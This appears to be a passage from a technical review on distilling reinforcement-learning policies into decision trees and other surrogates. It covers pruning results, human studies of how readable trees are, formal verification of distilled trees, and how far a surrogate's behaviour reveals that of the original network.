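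The return check is needed because a rarely visited node may handle an emergency. The user sets two limits, the largest loss allowed in one step and the lowest return allowed overall. Suppose a cart-pole tree starts at 488, and the user allows a loss of 10 points per step and a minimum of 439. The first pruned tree must score at least 478. If it scores 480, the next one must reach 470, and so on down to 439. (The pseudocode in the appendix takes the lower of the two limits where the main text takes the higher, which would remove the overall minimum.)

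This third method gave the best results on most tasks. On cart-pole, its last step reduced the tree from eight leaves to six while maintaining performance. A tree with six leaves has five tests and fits on one page. On acrobot, some pruned trees scored higher than the original.

On most tasks there was a point beyond which further pruning made the return fall sharply, whichever method was used. Where that point lies depends on the task, and it is not always the end of the useful range. These are some of the trees that the third method produced for the lunar lander with graded thrust, whose teacher was a soft actor-critic with a return of 262:

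| Leaves | Average return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 | 125.5 |
| 126 | 163.5 | 149.8 |
| 121 | 136.8 | 157.8 |
| 33 | 194.1 | 119.0 |
| 32 | 206.4 | 91.0 |
| 31 | 168.2 | 157.2 |

As the tree shrinks, its return falls to about half the teacher's at 121 leaves, recovers to 206.4 at 32 and drops again at 31. The 32-leaf tree has 3% of the original leaves and scores just above 200, the threshold for solving the task. Some of this variation is probably chance. With a standard deviation of 150, an average over 100 episodes would have a margin of error of about 29 points either way. A search that keeps the best of many trees also tends to pick one that scored well by luck, so the 32-leaf tree needs to be tested on new episodes before anyone relies on its score.

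Pruning cannot fix a tree that already performs poorly. On two simulated robots, the half-cheetah and the walker, trees with up to 1,024 leaves reached only 56% and 46% of their teachers' returns before any pruning. The method also checks only the return, so a pruned tree may agree with its teacher less often than the unpruned tree did. Anyone who wants to use the pruned tree as an explanation would have to measure its fidelity again.

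## Does a smaller model mean that a person can follow it?

Ringer and Tokic pruned a lunar-lander tree from 1,024 leaves to 32. Only tests with people can show how much easier the smaller tree is to follow. Most such tests have used classifiers rather than controllers. Participants answer questions while looking at the model, and researchers record their speed and accuracy.

### The same policy in another format

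In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues compared decision tables, binary trees, ordinary if–then rules, and oblique rules, whose conditions use weighted sums of the inputs. The participants were business students who had never used any of these formats. They classified examples, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. They were faster, more accurate and more confident with decision tables, and voted them the easiest to use.

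A decision table lists combinations of conditions with the outcome for each. The small mountain-car tree that CART grew from ten states looks like this as a table:

| Velocity | Position | Action |
|---|---|---|
| At most −0.0075 | Any | Push left |
| Above −0.0075 | At most −0.775 | Do nothing |
| Above −0.0075 | Above −0.775 | Push right |

The table has the same policy and the same two thresholds as the tree, so the number of thresholds cannot explain why people might do better with the table. The advantage may not extend to large trees, since a table needs a column for every input the tree tests. People who already know how to read trees may also gain less from tables than these students did.

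### The depth of the leaf in question

In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (2016), Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues tested 69 researchers, staff and students in Slovenia and Croatia. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves and sorted animals into classes such as mammals and birds by familiar properties. Of the participants, 52 completed all 98 questions and the other 17 did only the first task. Four of the six tasks were timed:

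| Task | Average time | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 17.8 s | 97.6% |
| Say what would have to change for the animal to fall into another class | 27.3 s | 87.7% |
| Check a statement against the tree | 15.9 s | 96.0% |
| Find an unusual property within a class | 25.9 s | 72.8% |

The strongest influence was the depth of the leaf that people needed to find. Piltaver and colleagues compared questions that differed in only one respect. In the classification task, when the leaf was deeper, participants answered significantly more slowly in 13 of 18 comparisons and rated the question significantly harder in 16, but their accuracy did not change.

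Extra leaves also slowed people down, except on trivial questions, such as those with an answer near the top of the tree. This makes sense because someone classifying an animal only has to read one path. The number of leaves mattered more when people had to scan the whole tree to find an unusual property.

When participants rated how easy 11 whole trees were to understand, their average ratings correlated more strongly with the number of leaves (0.97) than with the depth of the tree (0.57). In a direct comparison, over 90% found a tree with 4 leaves easier than one with 10.

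Piltaver and colleagues warn against applying these results to large trees. Dahlin and colleagues' smallest cart-pole tree has at most four leaves, well within the tested range. But their mountain-car tree of depth 7 probably has 83 leaves, over seven times as many as the largest tree in the survey.

Presentation mattered about as much as size. Participants compared pairs of trees on a scale from −3 to 3, where 3 means that one version is much easier to understand:

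| Preferred version | Alternative | Average preference |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn as a diagram | Printed as plain text | 2.31 |
| 4 leaves | 10 leaves | 1.92 |
| Meaningful names | Meaningless names | 1.54 |

Each figure comes from one opinion question, so the order is uncertain. Still, printing a pruned tree as plain text may undo much of the benefit of pruning.

Results also depended on the reader. Data-mining experts found the unusual property 89% of the time and students 64%. Adding a negation to a statement made it harder to check, and this had a larger effect than a deeper leaf or more leaves.

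### Extra lines and new concepts

In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested several kinds of complexity separately. Their models were decision sets, collections of independent if–then rules. The rules described the food preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. The researchers recruited 900 people online and kept 367, mainly by excluding those who failed the practice questions.

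Participants predicted what a model would recommend, checked a suggested recommendation, or decided whether changing one input would alter the result. These are the estimated increases in response time, counting only correct answers:

| Addition to the model | Medical version | Food version |
|---|---|---|
| One line | 1.2 s | 1.0 s |
| One term in the outcomes | 2.4 s | 1.6 s |
| One intermediate concept | 6.0 s | 5.9 s |
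| One repetition of the relevant inputs | 1.9 s | 0.9 s |

An intermediate concept is a combination of conditions that the rules use as a unit. For example, a model might define an alien as "restless" if it is coughing or sleepy, then use "restless" in several rules. The effect of adding concepts was statistically significant in both versions, and the effect of repetition in neither. (For lines and terms, the text of the paper reports significance only in the food version, but its table of results shows it only in the medical one.)

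A new concept therefore took about five or six times as long to process as a new line. Part of the difference may come from length, since each new concept brings its own conditions to read. To the researchers' surprise, people were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out the conditions instead of using a defined name for them.

None of these additions clearly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so participants probably dealt with most of the difficulty by taking longer.

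These results suggest that a short list of rules can be harder to follow than its length implies. Gevaert and colleagues' mountain-car controller has only two rules, but each depends on a term like "low", whose meaning is a curve that the reader has to look up. Readers also have to look up the meaning of a named quantity such as "offset" when a tree tests it. The tree may be easier to read if the test says "ball height minus paddle height" instead, even though that makes the printed tree longer. Neither idea has been tested on controllers.

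Participants in both experiments also had difficulty with "what if" questions. In Lage and colleagues' study, deciding whether a changed input would alter the result took 9 to 21 seconds longer than predicting the result. An engineer who can work out that a car will brake may therefore struggle to say what would have made it accelerate.

### Working out a distilled tree's actions

In *ReShap*, fifty participants received a decision tree for Ms. Pac-Man, distilled from a network trained with PPO, and worked out which action it would take in four game states. The researchers recorded their answers and response times, then asked them to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. The paper concludes that the method preserves human comprehension and trust, but it presents the results as charts and gives no average accuracy, response time or trust rating in the text.

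Even perfect answers would show little about the effect of size, because everyone used the same tree, with no larger tree or other type of model for comparison. The four questions can also cover at most four leaves. A high trust rating would be just as hard to interpret, since people may trust a tree that plays badly.

The questions also do not fit the tree printed in the paper. That tree first tests whether feature 13 is above 0.81, but the questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12. They do fit the tree in an earlier version of the work, *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, which describes the same test with 30 participants trained in reinforcement learning. With that tree, the second question has this answer:

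| Test | Value in the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 12 at most 14,173 | 6,893 | Yes |
| Feature 4 at most 2,305 | 765 | Yes |
| Feature 2 at most 6,695 | 6,188 | Yes, so take action 7 |

The participants therefore probably saw the older tree, which the researchers had trained on 36 selected states near the boundaries between actions. The 2026 method uses every recorded state. If the participants did see the older tree, their results and the returns reported in 2026 come from different surrogates.

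In this example, a participant can also reach the correct answer, action 7, by making three comparisons of numbers, without knowing what feature 12 represents or whether a ghost is nearby. Both versions of the paper acknowledge that the features have no clear meaning. A participant can therefore follow the tree perfectly and still be unable to explain why Ms. Pac-Man turned left.

There appears to be no study of how well people follow the same control policy distilled into trees of several sizes, and none that tests people on a Gaussian kernel machine. The nearest evidence on kernel machines is Vamshi and Yang's experiment, in which stored examples helped people anticipate a car's failures. But their controller stored only one example for each action, so the result is only weak evidence about a machine with hundreds of examples.

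### Freitas's case against relying on size

In a 2014 position paper on comprehensible classification models, Freitas argued against using size as the only measure of comprehensibility. Piltaver and colleagues cite this argument in criticising learning algorithms that equate comprehensibility with low complexity, and add that these algorithms can produce models too simple to be either accurate or comprehensible. On the mountain car, for example, the smallest possible tree is a single leaf that always pushes right. Anyone can follow it, but it never reaches the hilltop and doesn't show how the network does.

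The experiments support Freitas. Replacing "velocity" with "feature 12" makes a tree harder to understand but doesn't change its size. Changing a tree into a table or spelling out a concept can make a model easier to use without making it smaller.

Researchers disagree about what earlier studies found on model size. In 2011 Allahyari and Lavesson asked 50 students to compare pairs of classifiers. Piltaver and colleagues cite the study as evidence that complexity makes models harder to understand, but Lage and colleagues list it among studies in which larger models can be easier to interpret. Lage and colleagues suggest that differences in models, tasks, subject matter and definitions of interpretability may explain the conflicting results in this field.

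The main argument for counting leaves is that a program can do it after every cut and compare thousands of trees, which would be impossible if each comparison needed a survey. The count also doesn't vary from person to person, as ratings do. The correlation of 0.97 shows that counting can work very well when the trees have the same subject matter and are drawn in the same style.

Given those conditions, Ringer and Tokic can reasonably compare two pruned versions of one lunar-lander tree by their number of leaves. But the survey gives no reason to think that a tree with 100 leaves and a kernel machine with 100 support vectors are equally easy to follow.

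### A hundred leaves and a hundred cases

For a system with two inputs and two actions, a tree with 100 leaves and a depth of 7 contains about as many numbers as a kernel machine with 100 stored cases. The tree has 99 tests, each with an input and a threshold, and an action in every leaf, for a total of 99 × 2 + 100 = 298 numbers. The kernel machine stores two inputs and a signed weight for each case, plus the constants b and γ, for a total of 100 × 3 + 2 = 302.

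By this count the two controllers are practically the same size, but a single decision takes very different amounts of work:

| | Tree | Kernel machine |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the whole model | 298 | 302 |
| Numbers needed for one decision | At most 15 | 302 |
| Work for one decision | At most 7 comparisons | 100 similarities, then a weighted sum |

The gap widens with more inputs. With 9,216 pixels, the kernel machine would store and use more than 900,000 numbers, while the tree would still use at most 15 to make a decision.

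A reader can sometimes ignore most of the stored cases. Suppose the five most similar cases, together with b, give a score of 1.2. If the other 95 each have a weight of at most 1 and a similarity below 0.01, they can change the score by less than 0.95, so the five cases determine the decision and a computer could show only those. If the similarities could be as high as 0.02, the other cases could change the score by up to 1.9, and the five would no longer be enough to determine the decision.

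To check something about the whole policy, such as whether the tree ever pushes left at velocities above 0.03, a reader follows only the branches that such states can reach and looks at the actions in their leaves. In the animal survey, people took about 18 seconds to classify an example, with leaves up to seven tests deep. At that speed, tracing all 100 leaves separately would take half an hour. This estimate is rough, because a diagram with 100 leaves is harder to search but a reader can check neighbouring leaves together.

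A person cannot check the kernel machine one case at a time, because every case contributes to the score in every state. With two inputs, a computer can plot the chosen action across the whole range of states. It can do the same for the original network, as Dahlin and colleagues did for the mountain car, so nobody needs a surrogate just to see that policy. With four inputs, as on cart-pole, a single flat chart cannot show the whole policy.

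The right measure of size therefore depends on what the reader wants to check:

| Purpose | Useful measure |
|---|---|
| Check one decision by a tree | Number of tests on the path |
| Check one decision by a kernel machine | Number of cases needed to settle it |
| Check typical decisions by a tree | Average path length over the states it meets |
| Check a whole tree | Number of leaves, for trees with the same inputs and format |

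Piltaver and colleagues propose a measure that adds up the depths of a tree's leaves, each multiplied by a weight. The average path length is a version of this measure in which the weight is the share of states that end in the leaf. If a leaf after three tests handles 60% of the states and the others take at most seven tests, the average is at most 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 7 = 4.6 tests.

Rare emergencies can have little effect on this average. Piltaver and colleagues also suggest giving more weight to important classes. For a controller, the weight could instead reflect how much reward a wrong action would lose, as VIPER's weights do. This would favour trees that put critical decisions near the top.

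The total number of parameters, which Dahlin and colleagues use, is a poor guide to how hard different types of model are to read. A fairer comparison would distil the same network into a tree and a kernel machine, then give people the same states and time how long they take to work out each controller's action. The test should also include "what if" questions, since people can trace a decision correctly without knowing what would change it.

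## What does inspecting a surrogate reveal about the network?

A computer can check every branch of a decision tree, even one too large for a person to read, and either prove that the tree never takes a certain action or find a state in which it does. The result applies to the network only if the network and the tree behave alike in the states concerned, which cannot be determined by inspecting the tree alone.

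### Turning a tree into inequalities

Each path through a hard tree is a list of inequalities. In the earlier mountain-car example, the path to "push right" requires a velocity above −0.0075 and a position above −0.775.

The tree's conditions show that it never pushes left while the car is moving right. Pushing left requires a velocity of at most −0.0075, and moving right means a velocity above 0. No velocity satisfies both conditions. The tree does sometimes push right while the car is moving left, for example at position −0.5 and velocity −0.005. For a tree with hundreds of paths, a program called a solver does this check. It either finds values that satisfy all the conditions or proves that none exist.

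Solvers handle these conditions well because the conditions are linear. Soft trees and Gaussian kernel machines are harder to check this way because their outputs depend on exponentials.

Bastani and colleagues, who developed VIPER, used such conditions to measure robustness, the largest disturbance of the inputs that cannot change the tree's action. For each leaf with a different action, they compute the smallest change in the inputs that would lead there, and the smallest of these changes is the robustness. At position −0.5 and velocity 0.02, the mountain-car tree pushes right. Lowering the velocity by 0.0275 would make it push left, and lowering the position by 0.275 would make it do nothing, so the robustness is 0.0275. This result depends on the units. As a share of each input's full range, the change in velocity is 20% and the change in position is 15%, so on that scale the action at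 this state is more sensitive to position.

Bastani and colleagues measured the robustness of their 769-node Pong tree in five random states, which took just under 2.9 seconds per state. For a neural network, a specialised program called Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds in four of these states and had no answer for the fifth after an hour. It located the robustness limit to within 0.1, compared with 0.00001 for the tree. The DQN that the tree copied takes images as input, so the researchers used a different network for this test, trained on the tree's seven inputs. The comparison therefore suggests that trees were easier to check than networks in 2018, but the robustness of the DQN itself was not measured.

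The tree's size also affects computing time. The 7,967-node tree that DAgger needed for a perfect Pong score took 36 to 40 seconds per state.

### A losing case in a simplified Pong

Robustness concerns one decision at a time. To prove that a controller never loses, the solver also needs equations for how the game state changes. Bastani and colleagues did not have these for Atari Pong, so they built a simpler version in which a wall replaces the opponent. The screen is 30 units wide and 20 high, the paddle is 8 units long, and the ball's vertical speed is between 1 and 2 units per step.

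At the lowest speed, the ball needs at most 40 steps to travel down the screen and back up, so the researchers set out to prove that a ball starting in the upper half always returns there within 40 steps. Each return is itself a start in the upper half, so this would mean the player never loses. They gave the solver the opposite claim, that some start leads to a miss.

The 31-node tree played perfectly in the test games, as did the network it copied. The solver still found a losing case. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can move back and forth and miss it. Bastani and colleagues found two repairs. One added a test at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action in the states that caused the problem, and the other made the paddle one unit longer. With either repair, the solver proved that no losing case remained. Each check took less than five seconds.

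According to a footnote in the paper, the original network did not have this fault, although the researchers could not tell whether it had others. An engineer who read the tree to learn about the network would have wrongly concluded that the network had the fault. The proof for the repaired tree also applies only to the tree. It is valuable if the tree replaces the network, but if the network stays in control, it may still lose from a start that nobody has tried.

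### Perfect scores that do not prove safety

Average return can hide such cases in standard tasks too. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) checked cart-pole trees by following all possible starting states at once. The program begins with a box containing these states. The tree's tests cut the box into pieces, each with a single action, and the program calculates where each piece moves in the next step. If no piece ever leaves the permitted region, the tree is safe. The calculated pieces can be slightly larger than the true ones, so the program may report a safe tree as unsafe, but a "safe" result is a proof.

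None of the trees with nearly the maximum return passed this check for all 200 steps, and one passed for only 27. Some of these failures may be false alarms, but they show that a high score proves little. Bastani and colleagues' earlier proof for cart-pole covered only ten steps and used simplified equations of motion. They also found that neither their distilled tree nor its network was stable, or guaranteed to bring the system to rest with the pole upright, because a perfect score only requires the pole not to fall.

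König and colleagues then used the failures to improve the trees, tracing each failure back several steps and starting half of the new training episodes from there. This raised the average number of steps proved safe on cart-pole from 63.8 to at least 92.7. On a version of the mountain car with graded forces, it turned an unsafe tree into one that provably reaches the hilltop in 53 of 60 runs. They had trained their trees directly rather than copying a network, so they did not have to ask whether the results applied to one.

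### From a verified tree back to the network

Researchers who want to keep the network have to ask what its surrogate reveals about it. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, from June 2026, describes an attempt to answer this with teams of simulated drones. In the main experiment, five drones search a 20-by-20 grid for three targets and send each other short coded messages. A network controls each drone, and a tree with about 1,800 inner nodes copies it. The networks are not DQNs, but the copying method is ordinary behavioural cloning.

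When the trees' inputs included features that the researchers had designed, such as the distance to the nearest target, the trees matched the networks in 97.9% of held-out states. With the drones' raw observations alone, agreement was only 78.2%.

The researchers translated the trees into a form that PRISM, a program for calculating the probability of events, could check. They set thresholds for 18 properties, and the model met 16 of them, including all five that concerned safety. They also ran the original networks in simulation for 10,000 episodes and compared the results for six properties, five of which are shown here:

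| Property | Threshold | Model of the trees | Networks in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision | At most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Crossing the boundary | At most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Keeping a safe distance throughout | At least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Capturing all targets in 200 steps | At least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Coordinated capture | At least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |

PRISM checked a modified version of the trees in which each leaf sometimes takes a random action instead of its usual one. It examined the drones two at a time, using statistics from 1,000 simulated episodes to represent the rest of the team, and then added up the collision probabilities of all the pairs.

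The paper estimates an error of up to 0.08 percentage points per pair, or 1.68 points for the 21 pairs in a team of seven, and states that the total would still be well below the 1% threshold. That cannot be right, because 1.68 points alone exceeds the threshold. Even with five drones, which form ten pairs, errors of that size would raise the collision probability from 0.3% to 1.1%. The result is a careful estimate of how the trees behave, not a proof like the solver's result for the simplified Pong.

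To get from the trees to the networks, the paper first gives a worst-case formula:

probability of failure for the network ≤ probability for the tree + H × ε

Here H is the number of steps and ε is the share of states in which the tree and network disagree. With 200 steps and 2.1% disagreement, H × ε is 420%, so the formula gives no useful limit, as the paper acknowledges. To guarantee that the network's collision rate is below 1% when the tree's is 0.3%, ε would have to be below 0.0035%, or about one disagreement in 29,000 decisions.

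The argument therefore rests on the simulations. For the three safety properties in the table, the networks' results were within 0.6 points of the model's, which is good evidence that the model describes the networks well on this task. But the simulations measured the networks' collision rate directly, so an engineer who only wanted that number would not have needed the trees.

The paper also reports that 7% of the disagreements occurred in states where another drone was within two cells, and gives this as a reason why the safety results carried over so well. Whether 7% is low depends on how common these states are. The tree and network disagreed on 2.1% of all decisions, so disagreements in close encounters made up about 0.15% of all decisions. The two would therefore disagree in 1.5% of close encounters if those were a tenth of all states, but in 15% if they were a hundredth.

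Nobody is likely to read 1,800 tests per drone, so the paper suggests that auditors extract only the parts that lead to likely collisions, which have 8 to 15 nodes. These parts could help an engineer find the cause of a dangerous move if the network makes the same move.

### A shortcut in Pong

A readable tree may reveal a flaw in the agent's strategy that its score hides. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained small networks on lists of objects and the relations between them, then used VIPER to turn the networks into trees. They found that the Pong tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball when choosing a move.

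The opponent's paddle can indicate the ball's height because the game makes the paddle follow the ball with a small delay, so their heights are almost perfectly correlated. The paddle may also be a more reliable guide than the ball itself, which flickers on the screen.

The same correlation makes the tree weak evidence about the network. Even if the network had followed the ball, CART could have chosen the opponent's paddle for its tests, because the two predict nearly the same actions. To find out which one agents followed, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible in one version of the game, though it still played. The tree's score fell to the level of random play, and so did the scores of separately trained networks that played from pixels. DQNs had similar drops. Maps of the pixels that most influenced the networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which made the networks'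 play look sensible.

When the opponent is hidden, a network might fail simply because the picture looks unfamiliar. The modified game described earlier, in which the opponent stays visible but stands still after returning the ball, avoids this problem. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) describe a program that keeps overwriting the opponent's vertical position in the game's memory with its previous value while the ball is heading towards the player. All the usual objects are on the screen and the game is no harder, but the opponent's paddle no longer shows where the ball is going. This change also lowers the agents' scores.

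Blüml and colleagues also tested people on this kind of change, using altered versions of 15 games, most of them designed to be easier. Each participant practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes first. People's scores rose in 13 games. The networks, including DQNs, did much worse in most of them, and even the least affected type lost more than half its score in ten. The networks' scores therefore did not fall simply because the changes made the games too hard.

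The pixel networks therefore also used the Pong shortcut, although the tree had not been distilled from them. Reading the tree suggested what to test, and running the networks in a modified game provided the evidence. In the simplified Pong, the same test would have shown that the network did not share the tree's fault.

Delfosse and colleagues corrected the habit by removing the opponent from the list of inputs and training again. The retrained player could win whether or not the opponent was visible. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* instead edited its tree programs by hand, replacing the opponent's position with the ball's. That edit is quicker, but it repairs only the tree, so a network left in control would keep the habit.

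### Rudin's objection and the replies

Rudin argues against explaining black-box models partly because a perfect explanation would make the model unnecessary, so "explanations must be wrong" in some cases. A surrogate that agrees with the network 90% of the time is wrong about the other 10%. A reader who cannot tell which explanations are wrong has no reason to trust any of them, and an engineer looking for a fault has two models to examine.

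Even a surrogate that predicts every action correctly may use different inputs from the network. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's predictions, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin argues that COMPAS may not depend on race, because age and criminal history are correlated with race and could produce the same pattern. Rudin prefers to call such surrogates summaries of the model's predictions. The opponent's paddle in Pong raises the same problem, but in that case the researchers could break the correlation and see what happened.

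*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates Rudin's proposed rule that, for decisions that deeply affect people's lives, nobody should use a black box unless they can prove that no interpretable model is about as accurate. If the same rule applied to cart-pole, it would exclude the network, because a tree with at most three tests balances the pole for just as long.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* that an explanation only needs to be faithful enough to serve its purpose. They distilled the policies of simulated rescue workers into trees and had a language model turn the tree path behind each action into a short explanation. They then asked 29 people to predict the next action. The odds of a correct prediction were about four times as high with these explanations as with none, and 18 times as high as with the path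 put into a standard text template.

This shows that surrogates can help people, but it does not fully answer Rudin. The participants could not reliably spot false statements in the explanations. Some also liked explanations that did not fit the worker's strategy, reasoning that they might have fitted another one. People's opinions are therefore a poor substitute for measuring fidelity.

A better reply is that a program can run the network beside the tree and withhold the tree's explanation whenever the two choose different actions. This removes explanations of actions the network did not take. It cannot detect that the tree relies on the wrong input, which takes an experiment like the one with the motionless paddle.

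### What 99% agreement means over 1,000 steps

Researchers can also measure fidelity separately in the states where mistakes do the most harm, because a surrogate with high overall fidelity may still match the network poorly in those states.

A tree that agrees with the network in 99% of states will disagree with it ten times, on average, in a 1,000-step episode. If the disagreements are independent, the chance of an episode with none is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so an account of a whole episode based on this tree will almost certainly contain errors. The tree would need to agree with the network in 99.93% of states for half of all episodes to have no disagreements.

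How much they matter depends on where they fall. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 steps are critical:

| Where the ten disagreements fall | Agreement in critical steps | Agreement in other steps | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in other steps | 100% | 98.98% | 99% |
| Spread evenly | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| All in critical steps | 50% | 100% | 99% |

The trees in the first and last rows have the same overall agreement, but the tree in the last row is useless for explaining the decisions that matter most. The policy accuracy that Dahlin and colleagues report is also an overall agreement figure.

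A researcher can use the network's Q-values to find critical states, as VIPER does, and measure how often the surrogate and the network agree in them. If they agree in all of 300 independently chosen critical states, the true rate of disagreement is below about 1% with 95% confidence. At a rate of 1%, an episode with 20 critical steps would have an 18% chance of at least one critical disagreement. Agreement in all of 3,000 states would lower the limit to about 0.1% and that chance to 2%. States from the same episode are often similar, so a reliable test needs many episodes. If the purpose is to explain the network, the network should be in control during those episodes.
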